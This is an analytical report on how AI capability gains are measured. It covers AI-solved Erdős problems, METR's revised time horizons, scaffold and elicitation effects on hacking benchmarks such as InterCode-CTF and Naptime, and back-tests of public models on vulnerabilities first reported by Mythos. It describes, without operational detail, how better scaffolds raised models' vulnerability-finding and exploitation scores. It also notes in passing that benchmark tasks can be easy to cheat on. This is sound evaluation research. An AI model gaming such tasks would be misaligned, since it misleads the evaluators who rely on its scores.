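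Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's database of AI attempts at Erdős problems also showed few successes. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the success rates were 1 to 2%, with the successes concentrated among the easier problems.

Failures are also useful for dating discoveries. OpenAI's model did not produce a published result on roughly 3,600 of its problems. If the company names these problems and releases the model unchanged, they would serve as a task list fixed before release, and outsiders could watch for the first time someone gets the model to solve one.

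Adamczewski and Bloom recorded failures in some detail. They made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, and solved three more of the 68 conjectures. Their 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining 63 all failed. If each of those attempts had the same chance of success, that chance is very probably below 1.7%. Some of the 56 conjectures could have a much higher success rate, though, because each got only two to five attempts.

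### Easy problems, and attention in bursts

Bloom used to object to treating his website as a benchmark. Many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure, forgotten by mathematicians until the site popularized them, and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Exceptions include the unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183, which had been the subject of numerous papers. Bloom estimated that before he and Adamczewski selected the 68 problems, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that caliber, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

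This distorts a catalog's timeline. The easy problems tend to go first, so an early run of solutions may mostly reflect how many easy ones there were, and the rate of solutions could then fall even while models are still improving. A fixed selection of hard problems is a better guide. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's October release. That is a large advance in under three months, but the count doesn't show the lag for any one model, because Epoch AI includes solutions from every source.

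Dates also depend on when people happen to look. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, Bloom changed the status of 111 problems to solved, between five and six a month, some because someone had found a proof from years earlier. He then added a comment section, and a community of hobbyists and professionals formed around it. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the Columbia mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney started browsing the problems one idle evening that October. One enthusiast running the same search on a few dozen problems can produce a cluster like the one on October 13 without any change in the model.

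Attention can also fall. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because AI had made it pointless. If others stop too, AI's share of new solutions will rise even if its output stays constant.

The effect of a new model is particularly hard to separate from the effect of the new users it attracts. Barreto and Price started on the Erdős problems in December 2025 because they thought the newest models might succeed. They soon noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to write prompts that made a problem sound easier than it was. Price also began giving one chatbot's solution to a fresh copy to check, and repeated this until the proof looked workable. The new model, two determined users and better elicitation all arrived within a few weeks, and each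 could have contributed to the solution of problem 728. The catalog records only that GPT-5.2 Pro solved it. To learn how much was due to the model, someone would have to give GPT-5 the same problem, prompts and checking routine.

### What do 717 open-problem records amount to?

A much larger catalog, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026), draws on all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between March 1 and August 20, 2026. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each paper for statements about AI use and found 1,712 in which AI had contributed to the mathematics itself. These papers yielded 717 records of named open problems, of which the model labeled 510 as fully resolved, 93 as partly resolved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear. AI had helped prove 329 of the resolved conjectures and refute the other 181.

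The share resolved is 71%, compared with 1 to 6% in the searches above. The 71% can't be read as a success rate, because mathematicians usually don't write a paper when their AI makes no progress.

The records also vary in kind. Jin and colleagues' list of the 50 oldest problems marked as resolved includes the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem and Grothendieck's vanishing theorem. Mathematicians had already proved these theorems in the 1940s and 1950s, so the new papers presumably formalized known proofs or found new ones. The Erdős–Szemerédi sum-product conjecture is listed as disproved in two rows, each from a different paper. But the recent counterexample uses real numbers, and the conjecture for integers remains open, as Quanta Magazine explains. One paper on sets of integers accounts for three rows.

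The model column has its own errors. The row for the unit distance conjecture lists ChatGPT, though the counterexample came from an internal model that the public could not use, so a lag calculated from a ChatGPT release date would be meaningless. Other rows list several models from different companies, or none.

Jin and colleagues classified what authors wrote without checking the mathematics, and they advise against treating their total as a definitive count of open problems that AI has solved. Their better-founded result is that the share of papers disclosing a substantive use of AI rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. If each such paper had the same chance of resolving a problem throughout, the monthly number of AI-assisted solutions would have risen about tenfold even without any improvement in the models. Several new models came out in the same months, so the real increase reflects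 both wider use and better models. Changing disclosure habits may also have contributed.

### Why the total rate of discovery is not a lag

In August 2026, the evaluation group METR published *How much has discovery accelerated?*. It plotted dated discoveries in software security, mathematics and optimization, whether or not AI was involved, and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR then audited their work as best it could.

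The change was sharpest in security. METR counted CVEs, which are entries in a public register of software flaws, for several projects. The annual rate in the table assumes that the rest of 2026 continues at the same pace as the part METR observed.

| Software | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026, up to | Annual rate against 2025 | Marked as AI-related in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36, June 24 | 8.3 times | 15 |
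| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39, August 5 | 10.9 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox (browser) | 210 | 342, August 4 | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, August 11 | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI-related reports account for much of the increase at cURL and OpenSSL but very little of it at Microsoft, although reports often omit how the flaw was found. "AI-related" is also a loose label, and 14 of cURL's 15 such reports qualify because the finder works for an AI security company. cURL's developers rated 12 of the 15 as low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. According to the security company VulnCheck, the number of flaws exploited by attackers rose 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of all CVEs rose 45%. However, exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years.

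METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but it could not measure the acceleration well. Three problems from well-known older lists were resolved with AI's help in 2026: the Jacobian conjecture, problem 44 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green, and half of Green's problem 100. Previously, just under two problems on Green's list were resolved each year. METR also saw faster progress on the Erdős problems, but it had to date each solution by the year of the paper that Bloom cites, which Bloom advises against. The rate of these solutions had already risen in 2024, before AI was solving many of the problems, and METR has no good explanation for that.

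METR found no clear change in optimization. Its seven series included the training time of a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the best bound on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. The result surprised METR because researchers had announced many AI-made improvements to individual algorithms. Companies may be keeping their best improvements secret.

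These totals suit METR's question, which was whether AI is changing how much people discover. They include cases where AI only made a human faster, which a catalog of AI successes would miss. They can't give the discovery lag for a model. Suppose *D*(*t*) is the number of discoveries in month *t*, *H*(*t*) the number that people would have made without AI, and *F*ₘ(*a*) the number that model *m* contributes at age *a*. If the model came out in month *r*ₘ, then

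*D*(*t*) = *H*(*t*) + Σₘ *F*ₘ(*t* − *r*ₘ).

The lag depends on the shape of *F*ₘ, meaning whether a model's discoveries come soon after its release or much later. METR observes only *D*. A hundred extra flaws in June could all come from a model released in May, or ten could come from each of ten models of different ages. They could also result from spending. METR notes that Anthropic announced in April that it would donate up to $100 million in Mythos Preview usage for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A CVE's date is usually when the developer disclosed the flaw, which is later than when it was discovered.

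To calculate the lag between release and first success from the same data, METR would need the exact model behind each report, the model's release date and the date of the first successful run, but security reports rarely contain all three.

### When does a solved problem show a distinct capability?

Solving an open problem is evidence of a new capability if earlier models fail on the same problem under the same conditions and the new model succeeds reliably. Adamczewski and Bloom come close to meeting this test. On its own, the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two successes out of 68 and the other models' zero could easily be luck. But in repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 all six times and problem 126 all four times. A model of similar ability would very probably have solved at least one of the two in its single attempt at each, and none of the other four did.

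The date of a proof often reflects little more than when someone first tried the problem. Problem 74 is a clear example, because GPT-6 Astra solved it every time for less than $300. Problems 548 and 571 were each solved in only one of three attempts, so the dates of their proofs depended partly on luck and on how many attempts the researchers were willing to pay for.

How a model solved a problem can be more informative than the fact that it did. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that Price got a solution to problem 1196 from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, which seemed to have used a method that was totally new for problems of this kind. For the unit distance conjecture, OpenAI's model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the question. These results are better candidates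 for a distinct capability than yet another neglected problem solved with a standard technique. However, experts need time to judge novelty, and anyone who compiles a catalog from first reactions will have to revise some entries.

Solved problems are often not independent either. Seven of Bloom's 68 are about Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new insight could conceivably settle all seven. In OpenAI's October release, four other papers cite the proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they could lie. The proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other results from the same release. Counting each of these papers as a separate capability would count some ideas several times.

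One remedy is to count kinds of work instead of problems. Here the kinds might be finding a forgotten solution, solving a neglected problem by standard means, refuting a well-studied conjecture with an explicit example, and bringing in tools from a distant field. The first good example of each kind would set its date. That gives lags of 53 days for GPT-5, 24 to 26 days for GPT-5.2 Pro and 40 days for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's unit distance result came before release, so it has no lag. Other people would draw the categories differently. With these categories, hundreds of solved problems yield only three usable lags, each from a different model, which is too few to estimate how long discovery typically takes.

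## How far do a fixed model's scores change when it is tested again with later methods?

A repeat test can, in principle, separate the contributions of model and user that a catalog mixes together. Researchers test the same checkpoint twice on the same tasks with the same scoring rule, once with the original elicitation method and once with a later one.

Few published comparisons are this clean. Most put a new score beside an old one from somebody else's paper, and several things changed in between. Write *S*(*c*, *e*, *T*) for the score of checkpoint *c* under elicitation *e* on tasks *T*. The difference between the old score and the new one then splits into three parts:

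*S*(*c*₂, *e*₂, *T*₂) − *S*(*c*₁, *e*₁, *T*₁) = [*S*(*c*₁, *e*₂, *T*₁) − *S*(*c*₁, *e*₁, *T*₁)] + [*S*(*c*₁, *e*₂, *T*₂) − *S*(*c*₁, *e*₂, *T*₁)] + [*S*(*c*₂, *e*₂, *T*₂) − *S*(*c*₁, *e*₂, *T*₂)]

Only the first bracket is an elicitation gain. The second comes from changing the tasks, and the third from changing the model.

Testers often have good reasons to change the tasks, because some are broken or depend on a website that no longer exists. But removing 15 unsolvable tasks from a set of 100 raises a score of 40% to 47%, even though the model solves the same 40 tasks.

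Leaked answers can also inflate the later score. A fixed checkpoint can't absorb answers published after its training, but an agent with web access can look them up, and a person who has seen the tasks can tailor a scaffold to them. Answers already in the training data raise both scores, so their effect on the difference partly cancels out, unless the new scaffold is better at getting the model to recall them.

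Scores also rise when testers report the best of many tries. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task, a tester who allows ten attempts per task and counts any success will report about 97%. Trying several scaffolds has a similar but smaller effect, because people tend to publish the best score. If five scaffolds are equally good and chance moves each score by about 3 points from run to run, the best of the five will score about 3.5 points above their true level on average.

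Finally, the developer may have updated the model without announcing it, and sometimes two versions are in use under the same name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some testers had an early internal checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while others had the much stronger April 2026 version. Some people who thought the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking were looking at scores from the early checkpoint.

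A careful study reruns the old method on a version of the model identified by date, giving both methods the same number of attempts. It tunes the new method on tasks separate from those in the test. Ideally, it also publishes each task's result so that readers can see which ones changed.

### What moved METR's estimates in January 2026?

In January 2026 METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The models were mostly old, but some of the estimates changed a lot. These are the horizons at 50% reliability, in minutes:

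| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR also changed its tasks and its testing software, so the last column can't be read as a list of elicitation gains or as evidence that people had learned to use GPT-5 much better. METR went from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it also revised 53. Many of the revised or removed tasks had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute develops, and this changed the scaffold and the prompts.

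METR helpfully ran some models in both systems, and for three of them it did so on both sets of tasks. This allows a rough split between the effect of the tasks and the effect of the system:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

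The new tasks account, on average, for more than the whole increase in o3's horizon. Changing the tasks first raises the horizon by 23%, from 94 to 116 minutes, and the new system then adds 3%. Changing the system first lowers the horizon by 17%, and the new tasks then raise it by 53%. The order matters because the two effects interact, and neither order is the correct one. The geometric mean of the two orders is about +37% for the tasks and −8% for the system.

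GPT-4o's horizon, by contrast, fell by nearly half, and the same averaging attributes a drop of about 26% to the tasks and another 26% to the system. This split is very rough because METR rounded the figures for the new tasks to whole minutes, but it doesn't fit METR's general statement that the system accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed under any combination of tasks and system.

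METR ran two more models in both systems, using only the old tasks. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose 34%, from 122 to 164 minutes, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270. Across all the models run in both systems, changing only the software moved the estimates by between −35% and +34%. Much of that variation is noise. When METR compared the scores task by task, the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and o3, which had both done better in the old system.

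Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4 1106 was in these comparisons, so nobody can split their changes this way. METR ran a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in the old system, shortly before OpenAI withdrew the model. If that is the version in the first table, the new software did not contribute to its 35% fall. METR attributes the changes mostly to the tasks and random noise, and it suspects that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The confidence intervals are also very wide. GPT-5's is 68 to 281 minutes on the old tasks and 117 to 480 minutes on the new ones.

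The revision also affected the trend. METR's estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no model had improved in the meantime. The two estimates use somewhat different sets of models. A reader who combines scores from different versions of a benchmark could easily mistake a change like this for the discovery of new capabilities.

### GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF

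The largest reported gains come from hacking exercises. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver exploits a weakness in a program or file to find a hidden string of text, the flag. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such exercises at high-school level. Petrov and Volkov (2025) write in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that GPT-4o had scored up to 40% on this benchmark until five weeks of elicitation work raised the score to 92%.

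Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), who did the five weeks of work, report in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that the 40% came from GPT-4, which solved 40 of the 100 exercises in the original tests, and not from GPT-4o. When they gave each model a single attempt with a version of the original scaffold, GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 exercises and GPT-4o solved 26.

The error actually makes the gain look smaller than it was. With the right checkpoint, these are GPT-4o's results on the same 85 exercises:

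| Set-up | Attempts allowed | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, 10 actions | 1 | 26 (31%) |
| Original design, 10 actions | 10 | 43 (51%) |
| Final agent, GPT-4o only | 5 | 79 (93%) |

The gain from the first row to the last is 62 points, but some of that comes from allowing more attempts. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, and the gain between them is still 42 points even though the old design had twice as many attempts. The second row also shows why more attempts could not have closed the gap. If GPT-4o had had a 31% chance per attempt on every exercise, ten attempts would have solved about 83 of the 85. It solved 43, so its chance with the old design must have been close to zero on many exercises.

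In the old design, the model saw only its last five actions and the first 500 characters of each result. Turtayev and colleagues gave it the full history and up to 3,500 characters, installed the tools it had been trying to use, and had it write down a thought before each action. They later added a planning step and raised the limit to 30 turns. Their headline score of 95% used a second model, o1-preview, for the planning, so the GPT-4o-only figure is the one to use here.

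They also removed one ingredient at a time from the final agent, which solved 81 exercises with o1-preview's help. It solved 78 without the plan, 77 with 10 turns instead of 30, and 78 without the extra software packages. Among the changes that kept GPT-4o, the biggest drop, to 73, came from removing a feature that forces the model to put its commands in a valid format. No single change comes close to explaining the whole gain, so probably either the ingredients overlap or much of the gain came from parts they didn't remove.

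Part of the 42-point gain may not carry over to other exercises, because Turtayev and colleagues improved the agent by watching it fail on the same exercises they used for the final score. Some answers may also have been in the training data. When the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those may just have been easy. Subtracting all nine from the final score, and none from the earlier one, would still leave a gain of 32 points.

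### Naptime and the CyberSecEval 2 tests

In April 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of security tests on which every language model tested did badly. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reported using a scaffold they had built, called Naptime, to raise the top scores from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another.

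In the original tests, the model received the source code of a small program and had to reply immediately with an input that would make the program misbehave, without writing out any reasoning or trying anything first. Naptime let the model write out its reasoning and gave it tools to browse the code, run short scripts and use a debugger, with a limit of 16 steps. An automatic checker determined whether an attempt had worked.

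Unlike most such studies, Glazunov and Brand reran the original prompt themselves, with 1, 10 and 20 attempts, so it matters little whether their GPT-4 Turbo was exactly the version Bhatt and colleagues used. The elicitation gain was very clear on the first group, the buffer overflow tests. With one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 with the original prompt and 0.71 with Naptime. With 20 attempts, it scored 0.20 and 1.00.

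The result for the second group, called advanced memory corruption, is much weaker than it looks. The 0.24 was the best score in the original paper, but it wasn't GPT-4 Turbo's, which was 0.16. Glazunov and Brand had also added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, and this changed the test for everyone. On top of that, some of the programs turned out to have an unintended easy solution. The published tables let us take these effects out one at a time for GPT-4 Turbo:

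| Comparison | Original prompt | Naptime | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the headline, 20 attempts for Naptime only | 0.24 (another model) | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Same model, error detector and 20 attempts for both | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Same, with the easy solution removed | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Same, with one attempt each | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The gain on these tests is therefore somewhere between 6 and 23 points, depending on how many attempts one thinks a tester should allow.

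Naptime did little for weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 0.01 to 0.04 on the buffer overflow tests with one attempt, and from 0.19 to 0.21 with twenty. Glazunov and Brand say this is because the model has to chain several tool calls together correctly, which small models rarely manage. Another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had scored low partly because the original prompt didn't say what kind of solution the tests required. After the researchers added a sentence about it, the model's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

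### METR's small gains

METR had run a similar test in March 2024 and found much smaller gains. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, fixing servers, answering hard questions with web access, and estimation, and ran a series of agents on them. The first agent used the GPT-4 base model, which had been trained only to predict text.

The raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks with a basic scaffold. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, succeeded on 30% with the same scaffold. METR reports a difference of 26 points (the percentages are rounded) and notes that it is about as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. But OpenAI's training changed the weights, so the difference is not an elicitation gain in the sense used for GPT-4o above.

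METR then kept the June 2023 checkpoint fixed and gave the agent tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The extra work may still have raised the score, even though the 8-point gain was not significant. Each of the two rates has a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the errors are independent, the data fit anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points. METR listed reasons why the true potential could be higher, including its limited access for fine-tuning and several obvious techniques it hadn't tried. It kept the tasks out of the agents' development entirely, so the 8-point gain is free of the fitting that may inflate the InterCode result.

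Some changes to agents make them perform worse. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct (a simple loop of acting and looking at the result), did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

Skeptics of METR's time horizons often suspected that its general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back, since AI companies have put a great deal of work into their own coding scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026 METR compared the two kinds of scaffold on its new tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and with ReAct, and GPT-5 with Codex and with Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them.

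METR resampled its data many times to see how often each scaffold would come out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was if anything slightly worse. To check whether Claude Code was running out of tokens, METR gave it four times as many, and the time horizon barely changed. METR also reviewed the worst failures by hand and rescored answers that had failed because of a stray space or line break.

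This is decent evidence that the companies' scaffolds did not unlock much on these tasks, but weaker evidence about what they do in practice, because both are built for work with a person who checks in now and then. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also didn't test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex, though it doubted that doing so would more than double the time horizon. METR compared each company's scaffold with whichever of its own two had done better with that model in preliminary tests, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

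### When a method helps one model and hurts another

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and gave each model three attempts at each of 139 questions. The scaffolds were a plain ReAct loop, a team of planner, actor and rater, and a setup in which one copy of the model wrote a plan and a fresh copy carried it out.

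On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 6 points for GPT-5.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14 for Claude Opus 4.7. A software fault spoiled many of the Opus runs, and excluding them raises its gap to 28 points. The most capable Claude model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on these questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

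These gaps probably overstate the effect of the scaffold's structure. The best of three noisy scores will exceed the worst even if the scaffolds are equally good. The ReAct loop also used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, and Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. Still, a gap of 14 to 28 points in one model is hard to dismiss.

Starace also cites a report in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Anthropic released two different models under that name in 2024, so the 29-point difference should not be treated as an elicitation gain without checking that both scores came from the same model.

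A larger but less controlled set of comparisons suggests the same. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs many of them with both a general scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. On one benchmark of scientific tasks, the specialized scaffold made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the specialized scaffold helped some models and hurt others. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. All of these comparisons use the same general scaffold as their baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialized ones may fit their benchmarks too closely.

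The same can happen with prompts. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared an ordinary "think step by step" prompt with a stricter one that forbade outside knowledge and common sense, using grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o scored 97% with the strict prompt and 93% with the ordinary one, while GPT-5 scored 94.0% with the strict prompt and 96.4% with the ordinary one. In Khan's account, the strict rules stopped GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but made GPT-5 read the questions too literally.

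We can be fairly confident that the strict prompt hurt GPT-5, but less confident that it helped GPT-4o. GPT-5 was tested on 1,317 problems, and the difference of about 31 problems is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4o was tested on only 100, and the strict prompt's advantage of four problems could easily be chance. It is also unclear which model was tested as GPT-5, because Khan gives an identifier dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

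A gain found after release is specific to the model and method that produced it. A technique invented for a new model may do nothing for an old one, and the only way to find out is to test it on the old model.

### Giving old models the new problems

In back-testing, researchers give an older model a task that a new model was the first to solve. If the older model succeeds, it already had the ability and nobody had looked for it.

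Testers running a back-test already know the answer. Unlike the first discoverer, they know which file to open and what kind of mistake to look for, and it's hard to keep all of that out of the prompt.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 prompted a series of these tests. Anthropic restricted access to the model and described several old security flaws that the model had found in widely used software. If public models could find the same flaws, the case for the restriction would be weaker. The two flaws that received the most attention were a fairly straightforward one in the operating system FreeBSD and a much subtler one in OpenBSD.

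| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | The whole file and a plain request to find the flaw | No model found it | No model found it |
| David and Gervais | The whole file, with a cap on time and tokens | GPT-5.5 3 of 3, Claude 1 of 3, Kimi K2 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Vidoc Security | The file in chunks, with an agent for each | Opus 4.6 3 of 3, GPT-5.4 3 of 3 | Opus 4.6 3 of 3, GPT-5.4 0 of 3 |
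| Fort | Only the faulty function, with background | 8 of 8 small models | 1 of 8 fully |

Success rates mostly rise with the amount of help the models get. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports eight tests on each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026), a review of the evidence by a former penetration tester, reports that none of these models identified either flaw when given the whole file, and that they still mostly failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 found both flaws every time.

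If both companies graded their results fairly, this is an elicitation gain on the same model and the same two flaws within weeks. The likely cause is that Vidoc had the model split each file into chunks and then sent a separate agent to examine each one. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, so each "attempt" Vidoc counted on that file involved dozens of agents and presumably far more computation than one of Semgrep's. Vidoc's results table also omits how many false alarms came from the agents examining the other chunks.

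A detection score can overstate a model's ability if false alarms are not counted. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that eight small, cheap models all recognized the FreeBSD flaw when given the faulty function on its own. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models the repaired function three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. Models that call every function faulty would also have scored eight out of eight, so the original result is much weaker evidence of skill than it seemed. The prompt for the OpenBSD flaw also hinted at the flaw's location, according to the review.

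Fort's company, AISLE, sells AI security tools, as do Vidoc and Semgrep, so all three have a commercial interest in how people see Mythos. AISLE has partly answered the criticism about hints. Its *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner with small models repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look, but it doesn't claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

The most controlled of these tests is an academic study, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026). It tested three models on six flaws that had public fixes. For each flaw, the models got the right file and three attempts, without internet access. David and Gervais kept advisories, names and dates out of the prompts and graded every answer by hand. GPT-5.5 found the target flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, the Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The models usually reported a different but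 plausible suspected flaw in the same file.

These failures don't show much about what the models can do. Three failures in three attempts at a flaw are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% (at the 95% confidence level). Each stage of an attempt also ended after 15 minutes or 250,000 input tokens, whereas Anthropic had described a much larger search with many parallel attempts. David and Gervais don't claim that the models can't find the flaws with other methods.

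They may also have tested a different Claude model from the one they name. They call it Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give includes a May 2025 date, which fits the original Claude Opus 4. If so, the test is a better back-test, because that model is almost a year older than Mythos Preview, but it is a poor guide to what Opus 4.7 can do.

*Code-Augur* (2026) describes a scaffold that works out what a piece of software is supposed to guarantee and then looks for violations. In one case, using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the scaffold took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had first reported.

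Back-tests by the developer avoid some of these problems, because the developer can run old and new models under the same conditions. Anthropic ran all its Claude models on 41 software environments with known flaws, and the benchmark's creators checked the transcripts. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only those from Opus 4.6 onward made any progress toward exploiting them further. Epoch AI similarly judged from the public evidence as a whole that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that it was uncertain how much better it was at finding them, because Anthropic's partners had also started to spend far more on looking.

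A successful back-test also adds a catalog entry for the older model, but the lag between that model's release and the discovery can be misleading. Vidoc tried the FreeBSD flaw on Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had just announced the flaw, so the discovery date depends more on when the newer model was released than on how difficult the discovery was.

### Why some gains are large and others small

The cleanest comparisons, with the same model on both sides and a similar number of attempts, are these:

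| Model and tasks | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up | What the weaker set-up lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 2% | 71% | Any room to reason or try things |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 51% | 93% | Most of its own history, working tools |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), METR's agent tasks | 30% | 38% | Extra tools, a model to rank actions |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, buffer overflow | 1% | 4% | Any room to reason or try things |

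The gain seems to depend most on how badly the first test was set up. In the top two rows, the original testers had unintentionally prevented the model from working in any sensible way. A security researcher who could not take notes, run the program or look back at earlier results would also do badly. METR's basic scaffold already let the model run commands and see the results, so METR's later additions were refinements.

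In the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same handicap as GPT-4 Turbo, but removing it barely changed its score because the model couldn't use the tools. A large gain therefore requires both a model that is already good enough for the tasks and an earlier test that understated its ability. High-school-level tasks were well suited to showing such a gain with GPT-4o.

This may also explain why METR's 2026 result differs from Starace's. METR compared each company's scaffold with a general one that already suited the model. Starace gave every model the same three scaffolds, whether they suited it or not, and found large gaps. Replacing a poorly matched scaffold with a decent one can add 20 points or more, while replacing a decent one with an elaborate one often seems to add little. This is a guess based on a handful of studies that differ in many other ways.

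Publication bias probably exaggerates the contrast. A team that spends a month on a scaffold and gains 3 points is less likely to publish than one that multiplies a famous score, unless testing models is its job, as it is for METR. The typical gain from a serious second attempt is therefore probably smaller than the well-known examples suggest.

Even a competent first test may leave a lot to find. Developers train their models heavily on programming and general assistance, which most of METR's tasks also involve. METR pointed out in 2024 that dangerous skills may be further from what the developer has already optimized, and that easy improvements may be more common there.

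## How much of a later gain comes from spending more computation?

Vidoc Security may have succeeded where Semgrep failed as much because of extra computation as because of a better method. People who retest a model often change the method and increase the computation at the same time, and the extra computation alone might have raised the score.

### A score is one point on a curve

Suppose a tester gives a model up to 50 million tokens per attempt and notes how many it had used when it first got the task right. The same runs then show what the score would have been at any smaller budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, define the curve this way. If attempt *i* first succeeds after *κᵢ* tokens, the score at budget *t* is

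*S*(*t*) = (number of attempts with *κᵢ* ≤ *t*) / (number of all attempts).

If the curve is still rising where the tester stops, the score is a lower bound, because some of the unfinished attempts would have succeeded later. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

*g* = [*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

Remaining growth is measured by the slope, in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model whose score rises from 40% to 43% over the last doubling of tokens has a slope of about 10. The remaining growth is called weak if the slope is below 1.

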